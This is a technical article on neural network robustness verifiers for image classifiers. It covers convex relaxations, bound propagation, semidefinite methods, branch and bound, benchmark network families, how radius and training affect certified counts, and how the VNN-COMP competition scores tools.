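# Comparing neural network verifiers: robustness benchmarks, average lower bounds and certified counts

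## What a verifier computes

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove a statement about a trained network for every input in some region, whereas ordinary testing can only try inputs one at a time. The statement is usually about robustness. A change to an image too small for a person to notice can flip a classifier's answer, and researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example. A verifier that succeeds on an image has proved that no adversarial example exists within a stated distance of it. Exact proofs take a lot of computation, so most verifiers approximate, in different ways. Researchers rank verifiers mainly by how many test images they certify and how high their guaranteed bounds are on average. Both numbers come from a single optimisation problem.

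### The problem as a formula

A classifier $f$ takes an input $x$ (for an image, the list of pixel values) and produces one score per class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. Take a test image $x_0$ whose correct class is $y$, and allow every pixel to change by at most ε. The margin against a wrong class $j$ is the score of the correct class minus the score of $j$, and verification asks how small that margin can get:

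$$m^* = \min_{j \neq y} \; \min_{\|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \big( f_y(x) - f_j(x) \big)$$

If $m^*$ is positive, the correct class has the highest score everywhere in the region and the network is robust at $x_0$. The radius ε limits the largest change to any one pixel, which is measured by the maximum norm $\|\cdot\|_\infty$. Some work instead uses the Euclidean norm, with a radius ρ that limits the straight-line distance between the two images.

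An instance consists of one network, one input region and one property to prove. For a ten-class classifier, an instance contains nine minimisations, one per wrong class, and verifiers generally treat each as a separate problem with a single output. An instance restricted to one wrong class is a class pair. Some papers also call a class pair an instance, so ten images can be counted as 90 instances. Sign conventions also vary. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) subtract the correct class's score from the wrong class's score in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, so they look for an upper bound below zero.

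The network's nonlinear parts make the minimisation hard. The networks in most of these comparisons alternate linear layers with the function ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), applied to each neuron separately. A ReLU is active when its input is positive, which it passes through unchanged, and inactive when its input is negative, in which case it outputs 0. With every ReLU's state fixed, the network is linear and the minimum is easy to find. But $n$ ReLUs have up to $2^n$ combinations of states. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the network. Their proof had gaps. For instance, it relied on guessing a bad input and checking it, but didn't show that such an input has a reasonably short description. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*,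 repaired the proof by guessing the ReLU states instead and solving the remaining linear problem. They also showed that the problem is still NP-complete with only one hidden layer and one output.

That is a worst-case result, but verification was also slow in early practice. Reluplex, the solver of Katz and colleagues, could take several hours to find the smallest change to one input that would make a 300-neuron network misclassify it, according to Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*.

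So most tools bracket $m^*$ from two sides. A verifier computes a lower bound, a number the margin provably never falls below. An adversarial attack gives an upper bound. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, starts somewhere in the region, takes repeated steps that reduce the margin, and moves back inside whenever a step leaves the region. Every point it visits has a real margin, and the true minimum cannot be higher than any of them. An instance then ends in one of three ways:

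- certified, if the lower bound is positive;
- refuted, if somebody finds an input in the region that the network misclassifies;
- undecided, if the lower bound is zero or negative and no such input has turned up.

Papers differ on whether a bound of exactly zero counts as certified, but this rarely matters. Many papers take their labels from logic. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2025) uses "unsat" for the good outcome, a certified instance, because the search for a counterexample has no solution, and "unknown" for an instance its bound doesn't settle.

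A complete verifier decides every instance given enough time, while an incomplete one may return "undecided" however long it runs. Both kinds should be sound, meaning that they never certify a false claim, although rounding errors in real code can break soundness.

### One margin worked by hand

A margin with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show what goes wrong:

$$m(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + 0.5) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 0.1, \qquad -1 \le x \le 1$$

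For $x$ below −0.5, both ReLUs output 0 and the margin is 0.1. Between −0.5 and 0, only the first ReLU is active and the margin rises to 0.6, then stays there for larger $x$. The true minimum is 0.1, so the network is robust on the region.

Interval arithmetic, the method that needs the least computation, tracks only a lower and an upper bound for each quantity. The first ReLU's input lies between −0.5 and 1.5, so its output lies between 0 and 1.5. The second ReLU's input lies between −1 and 1, so its output lies between 0 and 1. The worst combination is 0 for the first and 1 for the second, which gives 0 − 1 + 0.1 = −0.9. No input produces that combination, because the second ReLU outputs 1 only at $x = 1$, where the first outputs 1.5. Interval arithmetic still includes it because the method does not account for the fact that both ReLUs depend on the same $x$.

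A convex relaxation keeps more of that information. It swaps the true set of network behaviours for a larger, convex set over which minimisation is easy. Because the larger set contains every real behaviour, its minimum is a valid lower bound. The usual choice for a ReLU is the triangle relaxation. Suppose the input $z$ of a ReLU lies between $l$ and $u$, with $l$ negative and $u$ positive, so that its state is not settled (the ReLU is "unstable"). The relaxation replaces the equation $v = \max(z, 0)$ with three inequalities:

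$$v \ge 0, \qquad v \ge z, \qquad v \le \frac{u}{u - l}\,(z - l)$$

These enclose a triangle with corners at $(l, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(u, u)$. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) notes that no smaller convex set contains the graph of a single ReLU over that interval.

In the example, write $v_1$ and $v_2$ for the outputs of the two ReLUs. The margin is smallest when $v_1$ is as low as its triangle allows and $v_2$ as high. For a given $x$ that means $v_1 = \max(0, x + 0.5)$ and $v_2 = (x + 1)/2$, and the relaxed margin is

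$$\max(0,\, x + 0.5) - \frac{x + 1}{2} + 0.1$$

This equals $-0.5x - 0.4$ to the left of $x = -0.5$, where it decreases, and $0.5x + 0.1$ to the right, where it increases. Its minimum is −0.15, at $x = -0.5$. The relaxation lets the second ReLU output 0.25 there, although ReLU(−0.5) is 0 and the real margin is 0.1.

This bound is much better than −0.9, but it still does not certify robustness. The network is robust, so no attack can find a counterexample, yet the triangle relaxation leaves the instance undecided. A low count of certified images can therefore mean either a fragile network or a loose relaxation, and we cannot tell which from the count alone.

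Splitting the region at $x = 0$, where the second ReLU changes state, closes the gap. On the right half both ReLUs are active, so the margin is (x + 0.5) − x + 0.1 = 0.6. On the left half the second ReLU outputs 0 and the first outputs at least 0, so the margin is at least 0.1. The smaller value, 0.1, is a lower bound for the whole region, and here it is also the true minimum. The first ReLU is still unstable on the left half, but the verifier doesn't need to split it. Because they can skip splits like this one, verifiers that use splitting can often finish long before checking all $2^n$ cases.

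The numbers $l$ and $u$ in the triangle are the intermediate bounds, and they strongly affect the final bound. If the second ReLU's input had been given the looser (but still correct) bounds −2 and 2, its upper line would have been $x/2 + 1$ and the same relaxation would have returned −0.65. In a deep network, a verifier has to compute intermediate bounds layer by layer, treating each hidden neuron as if it were the output. A network with millions of neurons has millions of these sub-problems, so tools usually use a faster method for this step, even when they compute the final bound with a slower one.

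### The families of verifier

**Interval arithmetic** is known as interval bound propagation, or IBP, in papers on neural networks. It takes little more computation than running the network, but the intervals tend to widen from layer to layer, as they did in the example. Verifiers use it mostly for quick first bounds.

**Bound propagation** is the standard method, and DeepPoly, CROWN and α-CROWN all use it. It starts from the margin, which is a linear function of the last hidden layer's outputs. It replaces each unstable ReLU with a line that lies below the ReLU if its coefficient is positive and above it if the coefficient is negative. This gives a linear lower bound on the margin in terms of the previous layer's outputs. Repeating the step leads back to the input, where the minimum of a linear function over the region has a closed form. For the maximum norm, it is the value at $x_0$ minus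 ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients.

The upper line is the top edge of the triangle. The lower line can have any slope between 0 and 1, and the choice affects the bound. In the example, slope 1 for the first ReLU gives a bound of −0.4. Fast-Lin, a forerunner of CROWN, gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, here 0.75, and gets −0.275. Slope 0.5 gives −0.15, the same as the full triangle. CROWN and DeepPoly choose the slope by a rule, while α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced this search and points out that, with the same intermediate bounds, the best slopes reach exactly the optimum of the triangle relaxation. α-CROWN can even get a tighter bound than a linear-programming solver, because it can at the same time tune the slopes behind the intermediate bounds, which the solver takes as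 fixed.

**Linear programming.** An LP verifier writes the triangle inequalities for every unstable ReLU and gives the whole system to a solver, which finds the relaxation's exact minimum (−0.15 in the example). Such solvers are slow on large networks and hard to parallelize on GPUs. Salman and colleagues used more than 22 CPU-years to solve these relaxations to optimality and measure how much tightness the faster methods lose. The optimal relaxation raised the certified radius only slightly, and the radius at which PGD found an adversarial example was still 1.5 to 5 times larger than the certified radius. They called this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

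The barrier applies to relaxations that treat each ReLU as a function of one number. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, got past it by relaxing the ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it, as a function of all the neuron's inputs. That takes exponentially many inequalities in the worst case, but an algorithm can find a violated one in linear time, so the solver adds only those it needs. (In the one-variable example each ReLU has a single input and the trick gains nothing.)

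**Multi-neuron relaxations** enclose several ReLUs at once and so keep some of the dependence between them. In the example, the smallest convex set around the joint behaviour of both ReLUs gives the exact answer, 0.1. Computing such a set for a whole layer is infeasible, so *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) approximates it for overlapping groups of typically three to five neurons. This certified up to 14% more images on ReLU networks than earlier methods. Larger groups would not make the approach complete, though. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) gives a small network whose true minimum is 1 but for which even the best possible layer-by-layer relaxation cannot give a lower bound above 0. Splitting the input region restores completeness.

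**Semidefinite relaxations.** Raghunathan and colleagues rewrite $v = \max(z, 0)$ as three equivalent conditions: $v \ge 0$, $v \ge z$ and $v(v - z) = 0$. The last is quadratic. Their relaxation treats all products of pairs of variables as new variables, collects them in a matrix, and requires only that the matrix be positive semidefinite (have no negative eigenvalues). The triangle relaxation is tighter for a single ReLU, but the semidefinite program (SDP) can be tighter for several together because the matrix constrains the neurons jointly.

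The running time of semidefinite verifiers grows with roughly the cube of the number of neurons, and *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) puts their practical limit at about 10,000 neurons. Its method uses the semidefinite idea to tighten bound propagation, adding one parameter per layer. It is meant for Euclidean radii, where ordinary bound propagation does badly because it encloses a ball of radius $\rho$ in a box whose corners, in $n$ dimensions, lie $\sqrt{n}\,\rho$ from the centre. On a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, α-CROWN certified 2.5% of the images and SDP-CROWN certified 63.5%.

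That gap somewhat overstates the method's advantage. A crude baseline, which just multiplies together the maximum factor by which each layer can stretch distances, reached 47.5% on the same network. A later paper, *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), acknowledges that SDP-CROWN suits networks trained to keep this stretching small but can be much weaker on others, and proposes a successor for those.

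**Branch and bound.** Branch-and-bound verifiers automate the split at $x = 0$. The verifier bounds the whole region, and if the bound is not positive, it picks an unstable ReLU, makes one sub-problem for each state, and bounds both. It drops the sub-problems it has certified and splits the rest again. The lower bound for the instance is the smallest bound over all the pieces. Reluplex loosely fits the same scheme, as *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) explains. Reluplex keeps a tentative value for every variable, repairs violated ReLUs one at a time, and splits a ReLU when repair keeps failing.

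Any sound method can supply the bounds, but not every one makes the search complete. Xu and colleagues showed that plain bound propagation does not, because two splits can contradict each other and leave an empty piece that bound propagation does not detect. They used an LP solver to check for this. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced β-CROWN, which builds the splits into the bound itself. On the piece where some ReLU input $z$ is at least 0, subtracting $\beta z$ with $\beta \ge 0$ can only lower the function, so the result is still a valid lower bound there, and a well-chosen β raises its minimum. Gradient ascent finds β along with the slopes. All of this runs on graphics processors, with tens of thousands of sub-problems handled at a time according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026).

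A complete verifier under a time limit behaves like an incomplete one. Wang and colleagues deliberately stop β-CROWN early and report the smallest bound over the pieces so far, which is sound whenever they stop. In a results table, "complete" therefore describes what the algorithm would do with unlimited time, and the undecided instances are those where it ran out of time.

A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra inequality that tightens a relaxation without excluding any real behaviour of the network. In the example, ReLU(x + 0.5) is never smaller than ReLU(x), so $v_1 \ge v_2$ is a valid cut, and adding it to the triangle relaxation proves 0.1 without splitting. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents GCP-CROWN, which lets bound propagation use cuts that link neurons in any layers. GCP-CROWN gets these cuts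 from a general-purpose integer-programming solver with branching switched off. On large networks, the solver may not produce any cuts before the time limit.

BICCOS, the method of Zhou and colleagues, derives its cuts from the branch-and-bound search. Suppose the search has certified the piece where neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive. Any counterexample must then have at least one of them active. If $s$ is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one, this condition is $s_1 + s_3 \ge 1$, and the verifier can use it in every other part of the search. The inequality may exclude real behaviours of the network, but only ones that the search has already certified.

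Several of these methods are part of one tool, α,β-CROWN. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) reports that by default the tool tries α-CROWN first and starts branch and bound only if the bound is too loose. The tool won the verification competition VNN-COMP in 2021 with β-CROWN, in 2022 with GCP-CROWN added, and in 2024 with BICCOS. A row labelled "α,β-CROWN" in a results table can therefore refer to quite different algorithms, depending on the year and the settings.

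## Choosing the networks, images and radii

Anyone comparing verifiers first has to choose the networks, the test images and the radius. These choices can affect which verifier performs best, and sometimes whether the comparison shows any difference between the verifiers.

Most comparisons use MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 28 × 28 grey pixels each, and CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs with 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel. Researchers scale these values to lie between 0 and 1, so ε = 2/255 lets every value change by up to two of its 256 brightness levels. A Euclidean radius ρ limits the changes to all pixels jointly. On MNIST, ε = 0.3 lets all 784 pixels change by 0.3 each, while ρ = 0.3 allows one pixel to change by 0.3 or all of them to change by about 0.011 each.

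### The benchmark families

Papers on relaxations tighter than the triangle often report results on the networks that come with ERAN, a verification toolkit from ETH Zurich. Four of these are fully connected MNIST networks named for their depth and width: 6x100, 9x100, 6x200 and 9x200. The first number includes the output layer, so 6x100 has five hidden layers of 100 ReLUs, and some papers call it 5x100. ERAN also includes two convolutional designs, ConvSmall and ConvBig, each for both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The fully connected networks and the MNIST ConvSmall were trained without regard to robustness. The MNIST ConvBig was trained with a method designed to make proofs easy, and papers test it at a much larger radius, ε = 0.3, compared with 0.015 to 0.12 for the others.

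Salman and colleagues varied the training as well as the network. They used two fully connected designs, MLP-A and MLP-B, and several convolutional ones, of which CNN-small is the smallest. A prefix gives the training method:

- NOR is ordinary training.
- ADV is adversarial training, in which the network learns from images that PGD has altered.
- LPD is a method that Eric Wong and Zico Kolter published in 2018. It computes a bound on the worst-case loss from the dual of the triangle relaxation and trains the network to lower that bound. Training then favours weights for which the relaxation works well.

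CNN-A and CNN-B come from Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*. Their solver, SDP-FO, handles the semidefinite relaxation with gradient steps alone, and its memory use grows only linearly with the size of the network. To test it they wanted larger networks than earlier semidefinite verifiers could handle, with no training aimed at verification. CNN-A has about 200,000 parameters and CNN-B about 2 million. Both had adversarial training, either on altered images only ("Adv") or with equal weight on altered and unaltered images ("Mix"). On CIFAR-10 the training radius was 2.2/255, slightly above the test radius of 2/255, and the suffix "-4" marks a network trained at 4.4/255. (The paper's architecture table gives CNN-A's second layer a stride of 1. On CIFAR-10 that would mean more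 than 700,000 parameters, so the stride of 2 in later papers is presumably right.)

The OVAL networks, from a group at the University of Oxford, serve mainly to time complete verifiers. The three CIFAR-10 networks, Base, Wide and Deep, were all trained with Wong and Kolter's method. Each test case compares the correct class with a randomly chosen wrong one, at a radius the group found for that case by binary search with an earlier branch-and-bound verifier. This avoids cases that were too easy or too hard for the verifiers of the time. Because the radius varies by case, the share certified does not measure accuracy at any fixed radius, so running time is the more natural basis for comparison. In *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021) report average verification times up to 50 times shorter than those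 of earlier complete verifiers.

These four families were all made for the maximum norm. For Euclidean radii, Chiu and colleagues introduced a new set of networks in 2025 together with SDP-CROWN. They retrained existing architectures to have a small Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a network can stretch the distance between two inputs. They first trained a network in the ordinary way, then trained a second one from scratch to imitate the first one's outputs, with a penalty on how much each layer can stretch distances. They said they did this so that the networks would have some real Euclidean robustness to certify and the comparison between verifiers would be meaningful.

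| Family | Networks (number of ReLUs) | Training | Usual radii | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERAN | 6x100 to 9x200 (500 to 1,600); MNIST ConvSmall (3,604) and ConvBig (48,064) | Ordinary; for verification on MNIST ConvBig | ε = 0.026 at width 100, 0.015 at width 200, 0.12 for ConvSmall, 0.3 for ConvBig | First 1,000 test images |
| NOR, ADV and LPD networks | MLP-A (500), MLP-B (200), CNN-small (4,804 on MNIST, 6,244 on CIFAR-10), wider and deeper variants | Ordinary, adversarial, LP-dual | ε = 0.02 to 0.4 on MNIST | MNIST test set for error rates; ten images per dataset for certified radii |
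| SDP-FO | CNN-A (6,244 on CIFAR-10), CNN-B (about 16,600) | Adversarial or mixed | ε = 0.1 on MNIST, 2/255 on CIFAR-10 | 500 test images |
| OVAL | Base (3,172), Wide (6,244), Deep (6,756) | LP-dual | A separate ε for each class pair | One wrong class per image |
| Lipschitz-regularised | Three MNIST and six CIFAR-10 networks (200 to 62,464) | Penalty on stretching | MNIST: ρ = 0.3, or 1.0 for the fully connected network. CIFAR-10: 24/255, or 8/255 for ConvLarge | First 200 test images |

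The table gives each network's size as its number of ReLUs. Papers often count other units too. For example, the "65 thousand neurons" of the largest SDP-CROWN network include its 3,072 inputs and 10 outputs.

Using the first images in the test set is sensible because it prevents a team from picking favourable ones. How many images a team can test depends on its slowest method. SDP-FO could need three hours on a GPU for one convolutional instance, and Salman and colleagues searched for certified radii on only ten images per dataset because the exact linear programs took so much computation. Certified accuracy also depends on how a study treats images that the network misclassifies without any attack. Chiu and colleagues keep them in the sample and count them as failures, so a network's certified accuracy cannot exceed its ordinary accuracy.

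Network families sometimes use different names for the same architecture, or the same name for different ones. On CIFAR-10, CNN-small, CNN-A and OVAL's Wide all have the same layers. The SDP-CROWN paper's MNIST ConvSmall is the MNIST version of that design and differs from ERAN's MNIST ConvSmall, which has no padding and about 1,200 fewer ReLUs. Even when the layers match, the trained weights differ between families. Anyone repeating a comparison therefore needs the original weights, not just a name like "ConvSmall".

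At least three of the five families are still in use. In November 2026, Chiu and colleagues introduced affine-image SDP-CROWN and tested it on the Lipschitz-regularised set, on CNN-small networks from Salman and colleagues, and on adversarially trained CNN-A networks from the SDP-FO paper. Neither of the two SDP-CROWN papers uses the ERAN or OVAL weights, but the regularised set reuses some of the layouts. Its ConvLarge has the same layout as ERAN's ConvBig, and its ConvDeep has the same layout as OVAL's Deep. The OVAL networks also became a benchmark in the verification competition.

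### Choosing the radius

The margin worked out by hand earlier, ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x) + 0.1, shows how the radius affects a comparison. If the region is $|x| \le \varepsilon$ instead of $|x| \le 1$, the network is robust for every ε, because the margin never falls below 0.1. For ε up to 0.5, interval arithmetic gives the lower bound 0.6 − 2ε, so it certifies the network only below ε = 0.3. The triangle relaxation gives the exact minimum up to ε = 0.5 and the bound 0.35 − ε/2 beyond that, so it certifies the network below ε = 0.7.

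Both methods succeed at ε = 0.2 and fail at ε = 1, so testing only at those two radii would make them look equally good. A count of certificates can distinguish them only at radii between 0.3 and 0.7.

The same thing happens on real networks. Salman and colleagues tested one normally trained MLP-B at three radii, both with the exact optimum of the triangle relaxation and with a fast approximation to it:

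| ε | Not refuted by PGD | Exact relaxation certifies | Fast approximation certifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 89.9% | 73.6% | 64.9% |
| 0.03 | 79.6% | 34.3% | 24.2% |
| 0.05 | 46.6% | 2.1% | 0.6% |

Raising the radius from 0.02 to 0.03 cuts both certified shares by more than half. At 0.05 the methods look almost the same, but PGD finds no adversarial example for nearly half the images, and a better verifier might certify many of those.

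Useful radii also have an upper limit, because a tighter bound makes no practical difference once PGD has found an adversarial example for an image. The radii worth testing therefore lie between the point where the weakest verifier starts to fail and the point where attacks start to succeed on most images. That range differs between networks, which is why papers rarely use one radius throughout. It also differs between verifiers. In the 2026 paper, the methods' bounds are close together at small radii, but at larger radii the bounds of α-CROWN and the original SDP-CROWN fall much faster than those of the new method.

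Papers often reuse radii from earlier work. This makes results easier to compare, but verifiers can improve until a benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. With branch and bound, affine-image SDP-CROWN certifies 84.5% of the images on the regularised MNIST ConvSmall at ρ = 0.3. For every other image, either the network misclassifies it or PGD finds an adversarial example, so no verifier can certify more of that instance set. Comparing stronger verifiers on this network will require a larger radius.

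### How training changes the ranking

Training affects the result at least as much as the radius does. The 2026 paper shows this most clearly because it puts regularised and unregularised networks in one table. Within each dataset, the networks selected below all have the same layers. The "Lipschitz baseline" is the crude method mentioned earlier. It relies on the "stretch bound", a product of layer factors that gives an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. The "PGD limit" is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which PGD finds no adversarial example.

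| Network | Stretch bound | Ordinary accuracy | ρ | PGD limit | SDP-CROWN (2025) | Affine-image SDP-CROWN | β-CROWN | Lipschitz baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST ConvSmall, regularised | 1.14 | 87.5% | 0.3 | 84.5% | 81.5% | 84% | 16.5% | 77.5% |
| MNIST CNN-small, ordinary training | 1,132 | 98.5% | 0.15 | 98% | 42% | 69% | 29.5% | 0% |
| MNIST CNN-small, adversarial training | 514 | 98.5% | 0.25 | 98.5% | 33% | 90.5% | 2.5% | 0% |
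| CIFAR-10 CNN-A, regularised | 0.99 | 62% | 24/255 | 55.5% | 49% | 51.5% | 20% | 39% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-small, ordinary training | 325 | 80.5% | 8/255 | 75.5% | 34.5% | 51.5% | 24% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv | 632 | 70.5% | 32/255 | 63.5% | 9% | 39.5% | 12.5% | 0% |

On the regularised ConvSmall, the original SDP-CROWN comes within three percentage points of the PGD limit and certifies about five times as many images as β-CROWN. On CNN-A-Adv, where the PGD limit is 63.5%, it certifies only 9%, fewer than β-CROWN. A reader who saw results for only one of these networks would overestimate or underestimate SDP-CROWN, depending on the network.

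These two networks differ in dataset and radius as well as in training, so the contrast between them doesn't prove that training is the cause. The other rows are better evidence that it is. All three MNIST networks have the same layers, and the unregularised ones had smaller radii, which should make certification easier. Yet SDP-CROWN certifies 81.5% on the regularised network and only 42% and 33% on the other two. On CIFAR-10, it certifies 49% on the regularised CNN-A and 34.5% on the normally trained CNN-small, even though CNN-small's radius is a third as large.

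The Lipschitz baseline shows why. If no layer can stretch distances by much, a small change to the image can only cause a small change in the scores. Write $L$ for the stretch bound. Moving the image by at most ρ can then lower a margin by at most

$$\sqrt{2}\, L \rho$$

where the factor √2 arises because a margin is the difference of two scores. For the regularised ConvSmall this is about 0.48, so the baseline certifies every image whose original margin is larger than that. For CNN-A-Adv the same formula gives about 112, and the baseline certifies nothing. The network probably never stretches distances that much. Each layer has some direction in which it stretches most, but the directions in successive layers need not line up, and the product assumes that they do.

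The original SDP-CROWN has a milder form of this problem. Its basic version encloses the possible inputs to each layer's ReLUs in a ball and computes the ball's radius by multiplying the same layer factors. But a layer turns a ball into an ellipsoid, which may be tilted and very narrow in some directions. According to the 2026 paper, the enclosing ball is nearly tight on the regularised networks. On the others, even the axis-aligned ellipsoid used in the more flexible version can be far too wide where the true shape is narrow.

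Affine-image SDP-CROWN keeps the tilted shape by describing the ReLU inputs as the image of the previous layer's region under the layer's own weights. An exact treatment would require a large, dense semidefinite program at every step, so the method replaces that program's matrix condition with a sufficient condition that takes less computation. It also chooses the slopes of its linear bounds freely, whereas the original takes them from α-CROWN. The experiments use the tilted shape only for the first layer of the unregularised networks. On the regularised networks, both versions use the same ball, so the gain of 2.5 points on ConvSmall presumably comes from the freer slopes. On CNN-A-Adv, where the new method uses both the tilted shape and the freer slopes, it gains 30.5 points, so testing only on the regularised networks would have made the improvement look minor.

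Results under the maximum norm are similar. Dathathri and colleagues tested two MNIST networks with identical layers at ε = 0.1, one trained against a linear-programming (LP) bound and the other against a semidefinite (SDP) bound. On the LP-trained network, the LP relaxation certified 79.4% and SDP-FO certified 80.2%, with a PGD limit of 81.2%. On the SDP-trained network, the LP relaxation certified 39.5% and SDP-FO certified 85.2%, with a PGD limit of 86.4%. The training bound therefore changed the semidefinite relaxation's advantage from less than one percentage point to more than 45.

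Training can change how tight a verifier appears, even when it isn't meant to help verification. Dathathri and colleagues tested CNN-A-Mix and CNN-A-Mix-4 on CIFAR-10 at the same radius, 2/255. The networks differ only in their training radius, which was 2.2/255 for the first and 4.4/255 for the second. The larger training radius raised the PGD limit by 2.6 points, from 53.0% to 55.6%, but the share certified by the LP relaxation rose from 5.8% to 26.8%. The share certified by SDP-FO rose less, from 39.6% to 47.8%. Ordinary accuracy fell from 74.2% to 67.8%. Describing a network only as "adversarially trained" therefore omits an important detail, its training radius.

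### Networks trained for verification, and networks that are not

There is a good argument for testing on networks trained to be verifiable. Anyone who wants a proof about a deployed network can train it that way, so results on such networks come closest to what the user would get. Salman and colleagues made a similar argument about their own convex relaxation barrier. They said a loose relaxation need not prevent a low certified error, since training may find a network on which the relaxation is accurate. Their example was interval arithmetic, which gives poor bounds on most networks but had produced some of the best certified accuracies of the time when used during training.

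Dathathri and colleagues argued for the opposite choice, networks they call "verification-agnostic". Training for provability rules out methods that may make a network more robust in practice but harder to certify. The training pipelines of large production systems are also often hard to change. And sometimes the property to prove itself contains a network. For example, a generative model may define which changes of lighting count as natural, and the verifier then has to handle that model even if the classifier was trained to be verifiable.

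Low accuracy is another drawback of the regularised set. Its MNIST ConvSmall classifies 87.5% of unaltered digits correctly, compared with 98.5% for networks with the same layers and no regularisation. The set's fully connected MNIST network has only 79% accuracy, and few people would deploy a digit classifier that inaccurate to get a proof of robustness.

The argument from deployment also depends on how good the verifiers are. With branch and bound, affine-image SDP-CROWN certifies 96.5% of the images on the adversarially trained MNIST CNN-small at ρ = 0.25. The regularised ConvSmall cannot reach that figure at any radius, because its ordinary accuracy is only 87.5%. With the 2025 verifiers, the regularised network was a much better choice for anyone who wanted certificates, but by late 2026 it no longer was, at least at that radius. The comparison is less clear on CIFAR-10, where the best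 results are 54% for the regularised CNN-A at 24/255 and 49% for CNN-A-Adv at the larger radius of 32/255.

The unregularised networks seem the more informative test for judging a verifier, as opposed to choosing a network to deploy. They show larger differences between the methods and are less likely to favour one by construction. The regularised networks come from the same paper as SDP-CROWN, and their training penalises the same layer factors that SDP-CROWN uses to compute its enclosing balls. Chiu and colleagues disclosed the retraining, which also helps the Lipschitz baseline, so the comparison isn't simply unfair. But a year later, tests on networks from two other groups showed how much of SDP-CROWN's performance had depended on the training.

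## Using the verification competition's benchmarks and scores

In most papers, researchers compare their own method with its rivals on networks they chose themselves. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020, offers a more neutral comparison. The organisers run every tool on the same files and on computers of equal cost. They also publish the networks, the properties and each tool's result files, so other researchers can reuse them.

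### How the competition runs the tools

Every network comes in ONNX, a general file format for trained networks, and every property comes in VNN-LIB, a text format for constraints on a network's inputs and outputs. A VNN-LIB file lists the conditions that a counterexample must meet. For the margin worked out by hand earlier, these would be $-1 \le x \le 1$ and $m(x) \le 0$, and a tool certifies the network by proving that no $x$ meets both. For a ten-class image classifier, the conditions are a lower and an upper limit for every pixel and an output in which any of the nine wrong classes wins. One file therefore covers every class pair in an instance, which in the competition also includes a time limit. Limits on single pixels describe a box, which suits the maximum norm, so the competition's image benchmarks are of little use for judging verifiers built for Euclidean radii.

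Some properties did not fit the VNN-LIB format. It had no trigonometric functions, so the team behind a power-grid benchmark built them into the network. Another team wanted to compare the output with a linear function of the input and had to add connections that copy the input to the output. VNN-LIB 2.0 came out in December 2025, according to an announcement on vnn-list, the competition's mailing list.

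Anyone can propose a benchmark, and the competing teams then vote on the proposals. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark joins the regular track if at least half the teams vote for it, and the extended track if it gets fewer votes but at least one. Many proposers also compete. The α,β-CROWN team, for example, proposed seven of the 2025 benchmarks, four of them in the regular track.

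Teams know the networks before they submit their tools. In 2025, VNN-COMP settled the list of benchmarks on 21 June and accepted tools until 14 July, which left about three weeks for tuning. The exact test cases stay hidden until the teams have fixed their parameters, and VNN-COMP asks proposers for instances generated from a random seed. A team can therefore tune its tool to a network but not to particular images. The results show what a tool can do after its own developers have adjusted it, and someone who runs it with default settings on a new network may get less. (NeuralSAT's developers say that theirs needs no tuning.)

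The organisers rent the hardware from Amazon, and each team chooses one of three machines that cost about the same:

- 64 processor cores and no graphics processor (GPU);
- 32 cores and a newer GPU with 24 GB of memory;
- 8 cores and an older GPU with 16 GB.

Equal cost is a sensible standard because a GPU helps bound propagation a lot but some other methods not at all. The benchmark's proposer sets the time limits, which can total at most six hours per benchmark, for example 100 instances at 3.6 minutes each. The organisers also measure each tool's startup time and allow for it in the limits. In 2025, startup times ranged from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 14.2 seconds for NNV.

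### From verdicts to a score

The 2025 score takes three steps:

1. On each instance, a tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, 0 for a timeout, a crash or "unknown", and −150 for a wrong answer.
2. The organisers add up a tool's points on a benchmark, divide by the highest total that any tool reached there, and multiply by 100. In the published tables, a negative total becomes 0.
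3. A tool's final score is the sum of its benchmark scores.

Suppose two tools, A and B, enter two benchmarks. On a benchmark of 20 instances, A solves 18 and B solves 12, so A scores 100 and B scores 66.7. On a benchmark of 100 instances, A solves 40 and B solves 50, so A scores 80 and B scores 100. A wins 180 to 166.7, although B solved 62 instances in total and A only 58.

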